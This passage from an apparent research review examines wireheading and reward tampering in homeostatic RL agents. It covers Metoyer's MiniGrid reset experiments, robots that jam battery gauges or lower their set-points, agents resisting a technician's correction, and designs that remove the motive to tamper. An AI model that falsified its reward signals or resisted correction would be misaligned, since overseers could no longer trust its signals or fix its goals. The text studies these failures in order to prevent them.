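The remaining premise is that an agent learns to do whatever earns the most reward. Pihlakas's tests give a reason to doubt this even when no tampering is possible. His agents moved around a five-by-five grid and received signals about their bodies, such as how much food was in their stomachs. In the "Food Unbounded" test, they scored by eating as much as they could. In the "Food Homeostasis" test, they also received penalties for having too little or too much food.

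Pihlakas trained three standard learning algorithms, each in three versions, for about a million steps per trial. When eating more was always better, one of them, DQN, scored between 19.86 and 19.88, almost the same as a set of hand-written rules (19.90). When eating had an upper limit, the hand-written rules scored 8.20, but all nine versions scored between −92.35 and −90.68, about the same as an agent that acted at random (−90.75). Keeping the grid layout fixed helped a little, raising the best score to −72.91.

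These algorithms, at least with this much training, had trouble learning when to stop, which shows that a bounded objective can fail to produce moderate behaviour. The results don't refute the argument about incentives, since the hand-written rules show that a good policy exists. The tests also can't confirm that bounded objectives prevent tampering, because Pihlakas describes no action that would let an agent change its hunger signal without eating or waiting.

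### A button that meets every need

Metoyer's agents did have such an action, the reset described in the previous section, which set all their needs to zero. The puzzles came from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds for testing learning agents. In DoorKey-8x8, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. In KeyCorridorS3R1, it has to pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball within 270 steps. The agent sees only a seven-by-seven patch of the grid. The reward for solving a puzzle is close to 1 if the agent is quick and falls to 0.1 if it uses all its steps.

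The agent had three needs, for exploring, grasping and opening. Each was a number between 0 and 1 that started at 0.5 and had a target of zero. Seeing a new view lowered the need to explore by 0.1, while picking something up or opening a door could reduce the matching need to zero. All three needs grew at every step, by 1/160 in some runs and 1/40 in others. Drive was the sum of their squares, so it started at 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. The agent's reward was the fall in drive plus the puzzle reward.

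Metoyer used an action called "done" as the reset, which normally does nothing in these puzzles. Taking it on the first step earns 0.75, the entire cap, just as jamming the gauge earns the robot 40. In both cases the agent gets the maximum relief without doing anything useful.

Metoyer trained agents with PPO, a learning algorithm that adjusts an agent's behaviour using estimates of how much better each action turned out than expected. The runs were done with and without normalisation, which rescales those estimates within each small batch of experience. Each run lasted two million steps and counted as solved if the agent's success rate over recent episodes averaged at least 90% during the last tenth of training.

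| Puzzle and setting | Solved with reset | Solved without reset |
|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, growth 1/160, normalisation on | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey, growth 1/160, normalisation off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey, growth 1/40, normalisation on | 1 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| DoorKey, growth 1/40, normalisation off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey, total | 2 of 80 | 71 of 80 |
| KeyCorridor, growth 1/160, normalisation on | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

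Metoyer had predicted that about 6 of the 20 KeyCorridor runs would still succeed with the reset, so the effect was larger than expected.

With normalisation on, PPO solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs when it received only the puzzle reward. Adding the needs at the slower growth rate raised this to 20 of 20, because the agent was also rewarded for finding the key and opening the door. Adding the reset as well lowered it to 1 of 20. An internal reward that the agent could fill by itself was therefore worse than no internal reward. This comparison holds only with normalisation on, because without it PPO never solved DoorKey from the puzzle reward alone.

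### What an optimal agent would have done

An agent that leaves the puzzle unsolved earns no puzzle reward, so it can't earn more than 0.75 in total. To check that solving it earns more, Metoyer found the shortest solution to each of the 200 sampled layouts per puzzle and replayed it with the needs switched on.

The shortest DoorKey solutions took 9 to 26 steps, with a median of 17. Pressing the reset before starting a 17-step solution earns 0.75 and delays the goal by one step. Reaching the goal then earns about 0.82 after discounting, for a total of 1.57 before small losses from growing needs. Across all the sampled layouts of both puzzles, the best routes with one or two presses earned at least 1.46. At the two DoorKey growth rates where Metoyer tested the reset, even the shortest route without a press earned at least 1.18.

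The comparison became closer when needs grew much faster. At a growth rate of 1/20, which Metoyer tested only without the reset, the shortest DoorKey route earned no more than the cap on 35 of the 200 layouts. Solving the puzzle could still earn more on all of them, but only if the agent dropped the key and picked it up again on the way, collecting relief twice for the same key. The best policy may therefore include some gaming even when it solves the puzzle.

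Metoyer also calculated the exact best policy for a smaller grid with two needs. This policy pressed the reset once at the slower growth rate and twice at the faster one before going to the goal. Doing so was worth only 0.012 and 0.048 more, respectively, than solving the puzzle without pressing the reset. So an optimal agent would have tampered, as the robot with the parcel does, but would have gained very little.

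The trained agents, however, picked up the key in 73 to 92% of episodes in DoorKey with the reset but opened the door in only 14 to 17%. Most episodes ran close to the 640-step limit. Metoyer used entropy to measure how varied their choices were. An agent that picks evenly among seven actions has the maximum entropy of 1.946, and the trained agents' median was between 1.84 and 1.94 in the four settings.

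When Metoyer replayed these agents on the 200 layouts, their average drive was only 0.018 to 0.043. They collected 93 to 96% of the capped reward but less than half of what the best solving routes earned. Judging them by the homeostatic reward alone would have been misleading. Their undiscounted reward was 0.71 to 0.74 per episode, compared with 0.56 to 0.74 for the agents without a reset in the settings where every run solved the puzzle. The undiscounted total equals the starting drive minus the final drive, so we can't tell from it how an agent relieved its needs or whether it did anything else.

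At the slower growth rate without normalisation, agents pressed the working reset button on 9.6% of steps, while agents for whom the button did nothing pressed it on 8.1%. This small difference supports the earlier conclusion that PPO failed to learn the puzzle, rather than learning to tamper. The gaps were larger in the other settings, so the agents did respond to the relief in those settings.

The cap made one form of exploitation less attractive. Metoyer also trained agents on an uncapped bonus that paid a fixed amount for every pick-up and door event. All 20 learned to exploit it, with about 297 pick-ups and 77 in bonus reward per episode. Under the same learning settings, without normalisation, none of the agents with capped needs and no reset learned to farm their reward this way. With normalisation, 9 of 20 fell into the unprofitable habit described earlier at a growth rate of 1/40,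 and 18 of 20 did at 1/30.

### Charging for the reset

Metoyer then subtracted a cost from the agent's reward for every press. The runs used DoorKey with normalisation on and the slower growth rate.

| Cost per press | Runs solved | Median share of steps spent pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0% |

On the smaller grid, the best policy stopped using the reset when the penalty per press exceeded 0.0114, which lies between the two middle penalty values. This threshold doesn't account for the need to explore, so the threshold for the full puzzle may be higher. With a penalty of 0.01, the best policy on that grid would press the reset once, at the start. PPO pressed it about 27 times per episode, for a total penalty of 0.27.

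Rough arithmetic helps explain why the change between penalties of 0.01 and 0.1 was so sharp. After a reset, each need grows by 1/160 per step. If nothing else relieves the needs, it takes about 9 steps before another press brings 0.01 of relief and about 29 before it brings 0.1. An agent can therefore press quite often under the lower penalty and still find each press immediately rewarding. Pressing that often under the higher penalty is immediately unrewarding, so the agent gets a clear signal to stop.

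Metoyer expected agents to keep tampering at a penalty of 0.1 and predicted only 3 successes, but all 20 runs succeeded. Seven of those agents still pressed the reset at least once per episode on average, so the penalty restored success at the task without eliminating tampering. The agents also learned more slowly, succeeding in about 60% of episodes averaged over training, compared with 82% at a penalty of 1 and 90% without the reset. A penalty is one of several ways to remove the motive to tamper, and it requires the designer to know which action to penalize.

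### A possible explanation

Metoyer suggests that the reset made random behaviour too rewarding. An agent choosing evenly among seven actions presses the reset about 91 times in 640 steps, so its needs never grow large. It already collects most of the capped reward, and its needs can teach it little more than when to press. The agent gets relief every few steps but only rarely reaches the goal, by accident. Because normalisation rescales everything in a batch together, the frequent relief could mask the learning signal from the occasional success.

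Metoyer did not test this explanation or measure a fully random agent, but a rough calculation supports the first part of the explanation. At the slower growth rate, an agent that pressed on one step in seven and had no other relief would earn about 0.69 after discounting, or 92% of the cap. Behaving better could therefore add very little homeostatic reward.

The training records also fit this explanation. Of the 80 DoorKey runs with the reset, 79 reached the goal at least once, and half of the 80 did so within about 27,000 of their two million steps. Two of the 79 went on to solve the puzzle, and only 7 of the other 77 had begun to learn it before their success rate declined. Most agents seem to have found the goal by chance and never learned from it, rather than learning the puzzle and then abandoning it for the reset. The role of normalisation is harder to establish. Runs with the reset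 also failed when normalisation was off, but so did runs with only the puzzle reward, so PPO may have been unable to learn DoorKey without some help.

Metoyer registered predictions before each of four rounds of experiments and reports how all of them turned out. The predictions were grouped into 23 hypotheses, of which 14 were supported and 9 were not. The failures include a formula for predicting when agents would farm their reward and the idea that growing needs would speed up learning. The reset displaced the task in both puzzles, as predicted. No outside service recorded when the predictions were fixed, so readers have to rely on Metoyer's account of the timing.

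The work is a single-author preprint, and its results come from one learning algorithm, PPO, on two small puzzles. Every run used the same settings apart from normalisation and one early change to the discount factor. These settings include a small reward for varied behaviour, which could matter a great deal when the failing agents are close to random. Metoyer did the optimality check after the experiments and assumed an agent that could see the whole grid, although the trained agents saw only part of it. The results are strong evidence that a cap doesn't guarantee safe learning, but weak evidence about how often other learners would fail the same way. The agents could also press the reset at any time without endangering themselves, because none of their three needs tracked a battery or body that could fail.

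## Whether a body that can fail deters tampering

A robot that jams its battery gauge at 80 and stops charging runs flat 40 steps later. This suggests a defence of self-regulating agents that doesn't depend on capping their reward. If an agent's body can fail, the agent won't last if it falsifies its signals, so those signals should keep reflecting its needs.

### The case for vulnerable machines

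In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) argue that an intelligent agent should have self-preservation as its own goal, as living things do. They propose self-regulating machines that use soft robotics, and hope these machines would evaluate their behaviour through something like feelings.

In *Need is All You Need* (2022), Man, Damasio and Neven criticise earlier "homeostatic" systems because designers chose an arbitrary number for the system to keep within a range, and nothing happened to the system itself if the number left that range. They built a neural network that recognises handwritten digits and whose learning rate depends on what it recognises. The digits 0 to 4 lower the rate, and 5 to 9 raise it. At regular intervals, the network decides whether to "ingest" the current digit by simulating itself learning from recent images at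 the old and new rates, and it keeps whichever rate gives better accuracy. Misreading a digit can therefore make the network worse at learning.

The researchers repeatedly swapped the labels of two digits. At 500 swaps per pass through the data, an ordinary network with a constant learning rate fell to near chance, while the vulnerable one kept improving. Without swaps, the vulnerable network was slightly less accurate than the ordinary one. So vulnerability can help a system adapt, but this design could also be open to tampering, because the network evaluates its options against stored labels. If it could overwrite those labels with its own guesses, it would appear perfectly accurate.

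*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) defines vulnerability as a loop in which an agent's internal state affects its ability to regulate that state. In one of the paper's simulations, an agent that runs low on energy can't move, so it can't fetch the food it needs. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) adds mortality, meaning that the agent can enter states it can't recover from, with no external reset to rescue it. It predicts that mortal agents will learn detailed models of their own bodies and be cautious about irreversible actions.

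None of these last three works discusses an agent that tampers with its own internal signals. Christov-Moore and colleagues list ways sensors can fail, such as damage, drift and low energy, but the environment or the state of the body causes all of them. The claim that a vulnerable body deters tampering therefore extends their argument. It holds only if the agent foresees that tampering would make its body fail, counts that failure as a loss, and has no way to tamper and survive.

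### Foreseeing the failure

A robot whose battery gauge is jammed at 80 gets no warning before its motors stop. In a simulation, the program can restart the robot after each death without erasing what it has learned, so over many episodes the robot can learn that jamming the gauge leads to a flat battery. Christov-Moore and colleagues' definition of mortality rules out such restarts. A robot that is mortal in this sense can't learn from its own death, so it needs a good model of its battery or earlier training in a simulation to predict what jamming will do.

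Surviving a danger can also make it seem smaller. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) studied AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable environment and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Each time AIXI survives a risk, it gives more weight to the hypothesis that its world is safe, compared with the true hypothesis that its world is risky. Only its death could count as evidence the other way, but AIXI can't learn from dying because the paper defines death as the point at which the agent receives no more observations.

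For example, suppose a robot thinks that interfering with its battery in a certain way is equally likely to be harmless or to carry a 10% chance of destruction each time. If the robot tries it ten times and survives, the probability it assigns to the dangerous hypothesis falls to 0.9¹⁰ / (1 + 0.9¹⁰), or about 26%, even if the danger is real. An agent that never tries the action can go on believing that it is dangerous. A model that predicts the failure in advance can therefore deter tampering, but the deterrent weakens if the agent tampers repeatedly and survives by luck.

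### Counting the failure as a loss

An agent can foresee death and still have no reason to avoid it. Under the difference form, a robot that has reached its set-point can only lose reward from then on, about 2.8 at a discount factor of 0.9. If death only ends the rewards, dying is worth zero, slightly better than staying alive. A robot with a jammed gauge also has no future reward to lose by dying.

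Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, trained an agent with a similar incentive. It played Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft, in which it had to eat, drink and sleep to stay healthy. It earned a reward of 1 the first time it completed each of 22 achievements, gained 0.1 for each point of health it recovered and lost 0.1 for each point it lost. With a discount factor of 0.99, losing a point and recovering it ten steps later is worth −0.1 + 0.1 × 0.99¹⁰, or about −0.01. Once the agent had few achievements left, staying alive brought little except such losses.

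In 10,000 test episodes, the agent ended 69.0% by entering lava, which killed it without any negative reward. Just before, at least one of its food, water and energy levels was at 2 or below in 99.2% of these cases, although its health was still full in 57.2%. This is consistent with the agent ending the episode before hunger or thirst starts to reduce its health. A second agent, trained with a penalty of 2 for death, didn't do this. But each agent was trained only once, and a penalty also discourages carelessness, so the comparison doesn't show how many of the deaths were accidents.

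Yoshida and Man's food-sharing experiment also suggests that the end of an episode doesn't deter an agent unless the agent loses reward as a result. One agent had food and could either eat it or pass it to a partner that had none. The episode ended for both if either stayed low on energy for ten steps in a row. Agents rewarded only for their own regulation rarely shared, even when they could observe the partner's energy, so their episodes stayed short. They shared once their own drive included the partner's. Yoshida and Man themselves interpret this as a result about empathy.

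The level form makes death more attractive. Starting from a charge of 40, a robot that charges honestly and tops up later receives a total discounted reward of about −74. A fatal crash would end these losses. Martin and colleagues prove a general version of this for an agent that knows its environment. Such an agent assigns death a value of zero, so it avoids certain death if its rewards are non-negative and some other action is worth more than zero. If all its rewards are negative, it seeks death.

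### How large the penalty would have to be

A designer can make death a loss by adding a penalty, P. Suppose the robot starts at a charge of 40 and jams its gauge on the first step. It earns 40 at once and its battery is empty after 40 steps. If the penalty arrives on the next step, its discounted total is

40 − 0.9⁴⁰ × P

Charging to 80 is worth 34.39. Honest charging is therefore better only if

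P > (40 − 34.39) / 0.9⁴⁰ = 5.61 / 0.01478 ≈ 380

At a discount factor of 0.99, charging is worth 39.40 and 0.99⁴⁰ is about 0.669. The gain from jamming is about 0.596, so the penalty has to exceed 0.596 / 0.669, or about 0.9. A much smaller penalty is enough to deter a more patient robot, because such a robot gains less from jamming and gives more weight to its eventual death.

Those figures leave out the later top-ups that a robot needs to keep running if it doesn't tamper with its gauge. They also apply only if a tampering robot jams its gauge immediately. It could instead charge to 80 first and then jam the gauge. That would save it only the small losses from later top-ups, but it would have 80 steps before it ran out of charge.

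| Choice to deter | Penalty needed at γ = 0.9 | Penalty needed at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming at a charge of 40, ignoring later top-ups | 380 | 0.9 |
| Jamming at a charge of 40, counting later top-ups | 504 | 4.8 |
| Jamming at a charge of 80, counting later top-ups | 12,800 | 6.1 |

At γ = 0.9, a penalty of 1,000 would stop the robot from jamming its gauge at 40, but the robot would still do better to charge fully and then jam it. The threat of running flat deters this robot least when its battery is full, because the penalty is then furthest away.

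Under the level form, each penalty in the table has to be 1/(1 − γ) times as large, because the gap between any two policies grows by that factor. The penalty of 380 becomes about 3,800, and the penalty of 0.9 becomes about 89.

Slow bodily decline creates the same difficulty. In Yoshida and Man's open-field simulation, energy falls by 0.001 per step, and an agent can't move once its energy is below −0.7. An agent that starts at its set-point of zero takes about 700 steps to reach that level if it doesn't eat or have an accident. At their discount factor of 0.99, a penalty that far ahead counts for less than a thousandth of its full value. Their reward formula has no separate penalty for death, and their agents can't falsify their energy readings.

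### Tampering and staying alive

No penalty for death deters an agent that can tamper without dying. For example, a robot that adds a constant 40 to its gauge reading keeps charging and holds its true charge between about 35 and 45. At γ = 0.9, this earns about 37.2, compared with 32.6 for honest regulation with the same top-ups. The robot has less charge for long errands, but it never runs flat. Lowering the set-point to 40 would also let it survive.

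The robot could even keep its battery near 80 and falsify only the number that determines its reward. To do this, it needs an accurate reading of the battery, such as from a second gauge, or from the original reading if the reward program uses a separate copy.

A robot with no accurate gauge could charge on a schedule. If it spent one step in every 11 on the charger, it would gain 10 points on that step and lose 1 on each of the other ten, so its charge would stay steady. If the battery instead lost 1.1 points per step away from the charger, the robot would lose 1 point every 11 steps on the same schedule, and starting at 80 it would last about 880 steps. If the charger cut off when the battery was full, the robot could avoid this decline by charging for longer than necessary. Vulnerability is therefore a better deterrent if the robot has only one gauge, falsifying it destroys the information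 about the charge level, and the robot can't manage its battery without that information.

Rewarding survival, instead of penalising death, can make this kind of tampering more attractive. Suppose the robot earns 1 − D/80 at every step while it is alive, where D is its computed drive, and nothing after it dies. The totals from a charge of 40 are then:

| What the robot does | Total at γ = 0.9 | Total at γ = 0.99 |
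|---|---|---|
| Charges honestly | 9.07 | 95.96 |
| Jams its only gauge and stops charging | 9.85 | 33.10 |
| Falsifies the reward program's copy and keeps charging | 10 | 100 |

At γ = 0.99, the robot has a strong reason not to let its battery run flat. But its best policy is still to tamper, because it can protect its battery and falsify its reward at the same time.

### Mortal agents with a delusion box

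Ring and Orseau reached a similar result for the delusion box, which lets an agent alter its own observations. In their model of mortality, the environment can read and rewrite the agent's program, and replacing the program in effect kills the agent. They first consider a "survival agent", which gets a utility of 1 whenever its program is the original and 0 otherwise.

They think it "intuitively clear" that this agent will avoid the box's interference, because false observations don't help it detect threats to its program. They don't prove this, and they note an exception for environments that modify the agent unless it uses the box. The agent's utility also depends on its actual program, which the box can't misreport. The equivalent for the robot would be a reward based on its true charge, but interoceptive tampering prevents the reward from tracking that charge.

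An agent that maximises reward behaves differently. Ring and Orseau argue that, under two special conditions, its best policy is the same as the survival agent's:

- The environment can replace its program only with a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to give zero reward.
- The agent still receives accurate information about the world, including its true reward, alongside the false reward from the box.

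While its original program is intact, the agent sets the box to give the maximum reward at every step. If the simpleton replaces that program, the reward is zero. The agent therefore gets the maximum reward exactly when its program survives. This gives it a reason to survive but doesn't deter it from using the box.

This equivalence applies to an optimal agent that already knows its environment. Ring and Orseau expect learning agents to approach the same behaviour but don't prove it. The accurate information matters because an agent that blinded itself to use the box would be worse at avoiding threats. Their goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace more of their observations, so using the box can conflict with survival. A goal-seeking agent might first find somewhere safe and then start using the box.

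The result also depends on the reward continuing for as long as the agent survives. Under the difference form, the robot earns 40 once for jamming the gauge and has no later reward to protect. If it instead earns 1 at every step from a falsified reading, it has a reason to keep its battery charged and to stop anyone from repairing the gauge. A charged battery is therefore poor evidence that the robot's reward is accurate.

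Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that agents motivated to persist might resist shutdown or correction. They reply that powerful agents with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that vulnerable agents may accept correction because they share priorities with people. But a robot with a falsified reward could share people's interest in keeping its battery charged and still resist having its gauge repaired.

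### Selection over generations

Natural selection can work against false internal signals even when animals don't foresee the consequences. Animals whose hunger didn't track their need for food would tend to leave fewer descendants. A false feeling of fullness brings no advantage by itself, because selection depends on whether animals survive and reproduce.

In *Artificial Id*, Shkolnikov (2026) simulated selection of this kind. Small controllers with 20 adjustable parameters took turns steering a simulated body. Each had a limited lifetime, which ran down 20 times more slowly near food. When one expired, a mutated copy of a surviving controller replaced it. The controllers received no reward and no information about their remaining time.

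Over many lifetimes, the populations evolved to steer by a food sensor. Shkolnikov then reversed the sensor's left and right signals. Populations that could no longer mutate spent less than 1% of their time near food. In all three runs with continued mutation, the populations found a new way to use the sensor and spent more than 40.5% of their time near food, the most possible with a constant push. So selection can correct for a misleading sensor, though three runs of one simple simulation are weak evidence of how reliably it does so.

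Selection can also favour behaviour the designer didn't intend. In an earlier version of Shkolnikov's simulation, selection favoured a constant backward push that kept the body near food without using the sensor. If a controller could have slowed its own lifetime clock, selection would probably have favoured that too, whether or not the controller stayed near food. A real battery is harder to cheat, because changing the record of its charge doesn't keep the motors running.

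An agent that learns within one lifetime follows its reward, and selection acts on its behavior only later. Man and colleagues make a related point about simulated populations, in which the designer removes the less fit agents but the agents don't register this. A designer could discard every robot whose battery ran out and copy the rest. This would remove robots that jammed their battery gauges and stopped charging, but not robots that falsified their reward and kept charging.

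Selection also can't prepare an animal for a form of access to its own brain that its ancestors never had. Olds and Milner's rats came from a long line of animals that had survived by eating, but they still repeatedly pressed a lever that electrically stimulated their brains.

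## Designs that remove the motive to tamper

Metoyer's penalty for pressing the reset button worked because the designer knew which action to penalise. Other designs change how an agent scores its plans or learns from feedback so that tampering brings no advantage, and the designer doesn't have to list every way to tamper.

### Judging the future by the present set-point

Lowering the battery target from 80 to 40 pays off for the robot because it scores each future step against the set-point it will have by then. Everitt and colleagues describe a design, current reward-function optimisation, that removes this advantage. They trace it to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who was designing programs that could rewrite any part of their own code. At every step, the agent does the following:

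1. It copies its present reward function.
2. It predicts the states that each available plan would lead to.
3. It scores all of those states with the copy, even if the plan would change the stored reward function along the way.
4. It takes the first action of the best plan, then starts again with whatever reward function it now has.

Suppose the robot, at a charge of 40, considers lowering its target to 40 and holding its charge there. If it scores each step against the target stored at that step, this plan is worth 37.2, compared with 32.6 for charging to 80, with later top-ups included and a discount factor of 0.9. If it scores every step against its present target of 80, the plan is worth about −0.5. Scoring against the present target also means the robot gains nothing by moving its target back and forth, or by going somewhere that triggers a rule lowering it. It gains nothing by writing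 a number into the reward signal either, because the planner scores predicted states, not the signal.

This design removes the motive to shift the set-point but not the motive to falsify the sensor. If reward is calculated from sensor readings, a gauge jammed at 80 matches the present target, so jamming still earns 40. The design also needs separate values for the charge and the target. Laurencon and colleagues' agent receives only the gap between the two, so it couldn't hold the target fixed while predicting the charge.

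### Which version accepts a correction

The design leaves open what the agent assumes about its own later behaviour. Everitt and colleagues distinguish "TI-considering" agents, which plan for later changes to their reward function, from "TI-ignoring" agents, which don't. (TI stands for time inconsistency, the change of plans that follows a change of reward function.)

A robot that plans for changes to its target predicts that a lower target will make it charge less in future, which counts as a loss by its present target. So it leaves the target alone, but it also has a reason to stop anyone else from changing it. Suppose a technician wants to lower the target to 60 because the battery has aged. By the present target, the change would be a loss of about 6 for a fully charged robot at a discount factor of 0.9, and about 15 at 0.99. The robot would accept any smaller loss to avoid the technician.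 A higher discount factor strengthens this resistance, although it weakens the motive to jam the gauge.

If a robot ignores possible changes to its target, it plans as if it will go on aiming for 80 whatever happens to the stored number. It gains nothing by lowering the target or keeping the technician away. Once she has entered 60, it aims for 60. But it also has no reason to protect the number from a memory fault or a vandal.

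Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with their grid of rocks and diamonds. In one version, the reward rule starts out wrongly favouring rocks, and passing the user corrects it. The best policy for an agent that plans for changes to the rule is to avoid the user and collect rocks. An agent that ignores such changes doesn't avoid the user, so it receives the correction and collects diamonds. Designers may not be able to choose freely between these two kinds of agent. Everitt and colleagues suggest that some variants of SARSA, an algorithm that learns from the action the agent will actually take next, may naturally plan for changes. Q-learning, which assumes the agent will take the best next action, may ignore them.

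Even a TI-ignoring robot can have a reason to tamper with its stored target if that target affects anything besides the robot's own reward. For example, if a charging station serves robots with high targets first, raising the target gets the robot charged sooner, which scores better even under the old target.

Ignoring changes also prevents the robot from preparing for them. If the technician always raises the target to 95 before a long errand, the robot won't start charging early. Everitt and colleagues therefore consider agents that treat the right reward function as an unknown fact. Such a robot uses the technician's settings as evidence about the best charge for the battery, and it would learn nothing by overwriting the stored number. It has a reason to influence the technician only if doing so makes her more informative, though that could include pestering or coercing her. It will also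 disregard a correction it considers uninformative, and its designer has to supply the assumptions behind that judgement.

In another version, the robot uses the target that the technician would have set if the robot had followed a fixed, harmless policy, such as waiting at its dock. Manipulating her doesn't change this target, because the robot wouldn't have manipulated her under that policy. But the robot may also ignore a sensible correction that she made only because of something that happened on an errand.

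### Scoring the believed charge

A designer can protect the gauge by basing the reward on what the agent believes about its battery and using the reading only as evidence. Hibbard (2011) proposed this in *Model-based Utility Functions* as an answer to Ring and Orseau's delusion box. His agent first learns a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then computes utility from the state of that model.

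The robot's model would represent the charge, the condition of the gauge and the reading separately. When the robot considers jamming the gauge, the model predicts a reading of 80 and a charge of 39. Since the reward comes from the predicted charge, jamming earns −1 on that step, the same as doing nothing. The table combines this idea with the choice of set-point. Its figures use the difference form, a discount factor of 0.9 and a starting charge of 40.

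| What the planner scores | Charge to 80 and top up | Jam the gauge at 80 and stop charging | Lower the target to 40 and hold the charge there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted reading, against the target stored at each step | 32.6 | 40 | 37.2 |
| Predicted reading, against the present target | 32.6 | 40 | −0.5 |
| Predicted charge, against the target stored at each step | 32.6 | −9.85 | 37.2 |
| Predicted charge, against the present target | 32.6 | −9.85 | −0.5 |

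Honest charging is the best option only in the last row. Everitt and colleagues likewise recommend combining belief-based rewards with current reward-function optimisation. The combination also removes the motive for artificial satiation, provided the model correctly predicts that docking at a dead charger adds no charge.

Hibbard supports his proposal with two small examples. In one, the agent can see a switch that keeps its value for four steps and then takes a random one. The agent earns 1 whenever it correctly guesses the next value, and it can overwrite its own view of the switch. Watching the switch lets it guess three of every four values with certainty and the other with even odds, for an average of 0.875. Its average falls to 0.5 if it permanently overwrites its view, so it has a reason to keep watching.

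These examples make accurate information more valuable than it might be to a robot. Hibbard's agents can't affect the variable their utility depends on. They earn utility only by guessing it, so they need to keep observing their environment. The robot's reward depends on its actual charge. If its battery always loses exactly 1 and the charger always adds exactly 10, the robot can work out its charge by counting steps, so it neither gains nor loses by jamming the gauge. Hibbard acknowledges that an agent with an accurate model of a fully predictable environment no longer needs to observe it.

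In a less predictable world, it matters whether the program averages the possible charges before or after computing drive. Suppose the robot thinks its charge is equally likely to be 70 or 90. The average charge is 80, which gives a drive of zero, but the average drive is 10. If the program computes drive from the average charge, the uncertainty doesn't raise the drive. If it averages the drives instead, losing the gauge raises the drive the robot expects, which gives it a reason to keep the gauge working.

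### When the model is wrong

A planner that foresees a false reading gains nothing from it, but it needs the right model to foresee one. Suppose the robot knocks its gauge and the reading jumps from 40 to 80. If, under its model, a knock has a 10% chance of disturbing the gauge in this way and a 0.1% chance of adding 40 to the charge, the probability that the charge really rose is 0.1/10.1, or about 1%, so the robot still believes it needs to charge. But if the robot assumes the gauge is always right, it concludes that knocking the gauge charges the battery and plans to knock it again.

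Training may not correct such a model. If it learns only to predict readings, it can do so perfectly after the sensor jams at 80 by always predicting 80. According to Everitt and colleagues, training gives a model an incentive to represent the true state only if some possible observation would reveal that state. The robot's motors eventually stopping would reveal an empty battery, but a robot that spends its training near a charger may never let its battery run down that far.

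Hibbard later argued that inaccurate models cause serious failures much simpler than wireheading. His example, in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), is a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair. This doesn't fully answer the problem, because a robot's model can be good enough for every errand and still be wrong about what happens when the gauge fails. Planning for high reward leads the robot towards that error, just as it led the earlier robot to the charger whose benefit it most overestimated.

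The designer also has to find the battery's charge inside a model that the agent has learned. Hibbard proposes writing a specification, such as a description of the relevant quantity, and having a program match it to something in the model, but he leaves the details open. Further learning can break the match. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, a model represents 90% confidence in one state as (0.9, 0.1), and its replacement represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). An unchanged reward function would then encourage the opposite behaviour. An agent that anticipates this may resist updates to its model, including a technician's correction of how it interprets the gauge. If a simulated need has no physical quantity behind it, the specification may have nothing to match except the stored number.

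Scoring the whole history of actions and readings might avoid the problem of interpreting beliefs. The robot's program could give no reward for a reading that jumps by 40 when the robot hasn't been at a charger. Everitt and colleagues show that whenever a fixed policy can reliably do the task, some history-based reward avoids input tampering, because the program could reward only that policy's actions. But a designer who already knew the right actions could program them directly. A practical version would have to detect false histories that nobody had foreseen.

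### Evidence that the agent can choose

An agent that treats reward as evidence of what it should want, rather than as the thing to maximise, can still wirehead. Suppose the robot believes there is a 75% chance that its battery should be at 80 and a 25% chance that it should be at 40. It will receive a signal of 1 if its charge is right and 0 if it isn't. Charging to 80 has an expected value of 0.75. But if the robot stays at 40 and tampers with the signal so that it always reads 1, it will conclude that 40 was right, so it expects a value of 1.

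This resembles a set-point shift, except that the robot moves its target by manipulating the evidence for it. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) describes a chess-playing agent that does the same. It deliberately loses and sets its sensor to report the highest reward, which convinces the agent that the goal was to lose.

An agent can make a similar mistake without planning to. Suppose the robot learns what the technician wants by watching her gestures, and a faulty camera at one dock reverses left and right. When she points away from the dock, the robot sees her pointing towards it. If the robot assumes that its camera works unless something suggests otherwise, it will conclude that she wants it at the dock, and every further gesture will strengthen that belief.

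Everitt and Hutter's solution is to restrict which actions the agent can consider. Their agent keeps two sets of beliefs about the signal. B(r | s) is the probability that it will observe reward r in state s, including the effects of any interference with the sensor. C(r | s) is the probability of r if the signal honestly reported how good the state is, given the agent's uncertainty about the true goal. The agent can take an action only if, for every state the action might lead to and every possible reward,

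B(r | s) = C(r | s)

If the robot fixes the signal at 1 with its charge at 40, it is certain to see a 1, so B is 1. An honest signal would be 1 with probability only 0.25, so the action is forbidden. If it charges to 80 and leaves the signal alone, both probabilities are 0.75, so the action is allowed. The robot chooses between charging, worth 0.75, and staying at 40 with an honest signal, worth 0.25.

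To see why this removes the motive, let u be a possible goal and C(u) its probability before the action. By Bayes' rule, the agent's belief in u after observing r is C(u) × C(r | s, u) / C(r | s). The agent averages this belief over the rewards it expects to observe, weighting each by B(r | s). When B and C are equal, they cancel, and the average is simply C(u). The agent can still learn from whichever reward it observes, but it can't choose an action because it expects the evidence to favour a particular goal. The value of an allowed action reduces to

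sum over s and u of B(s | a) × C(u) × u(s)

where B(s | a) is the probability that action a leads to state s. The observed reward no longer appears in this formula.

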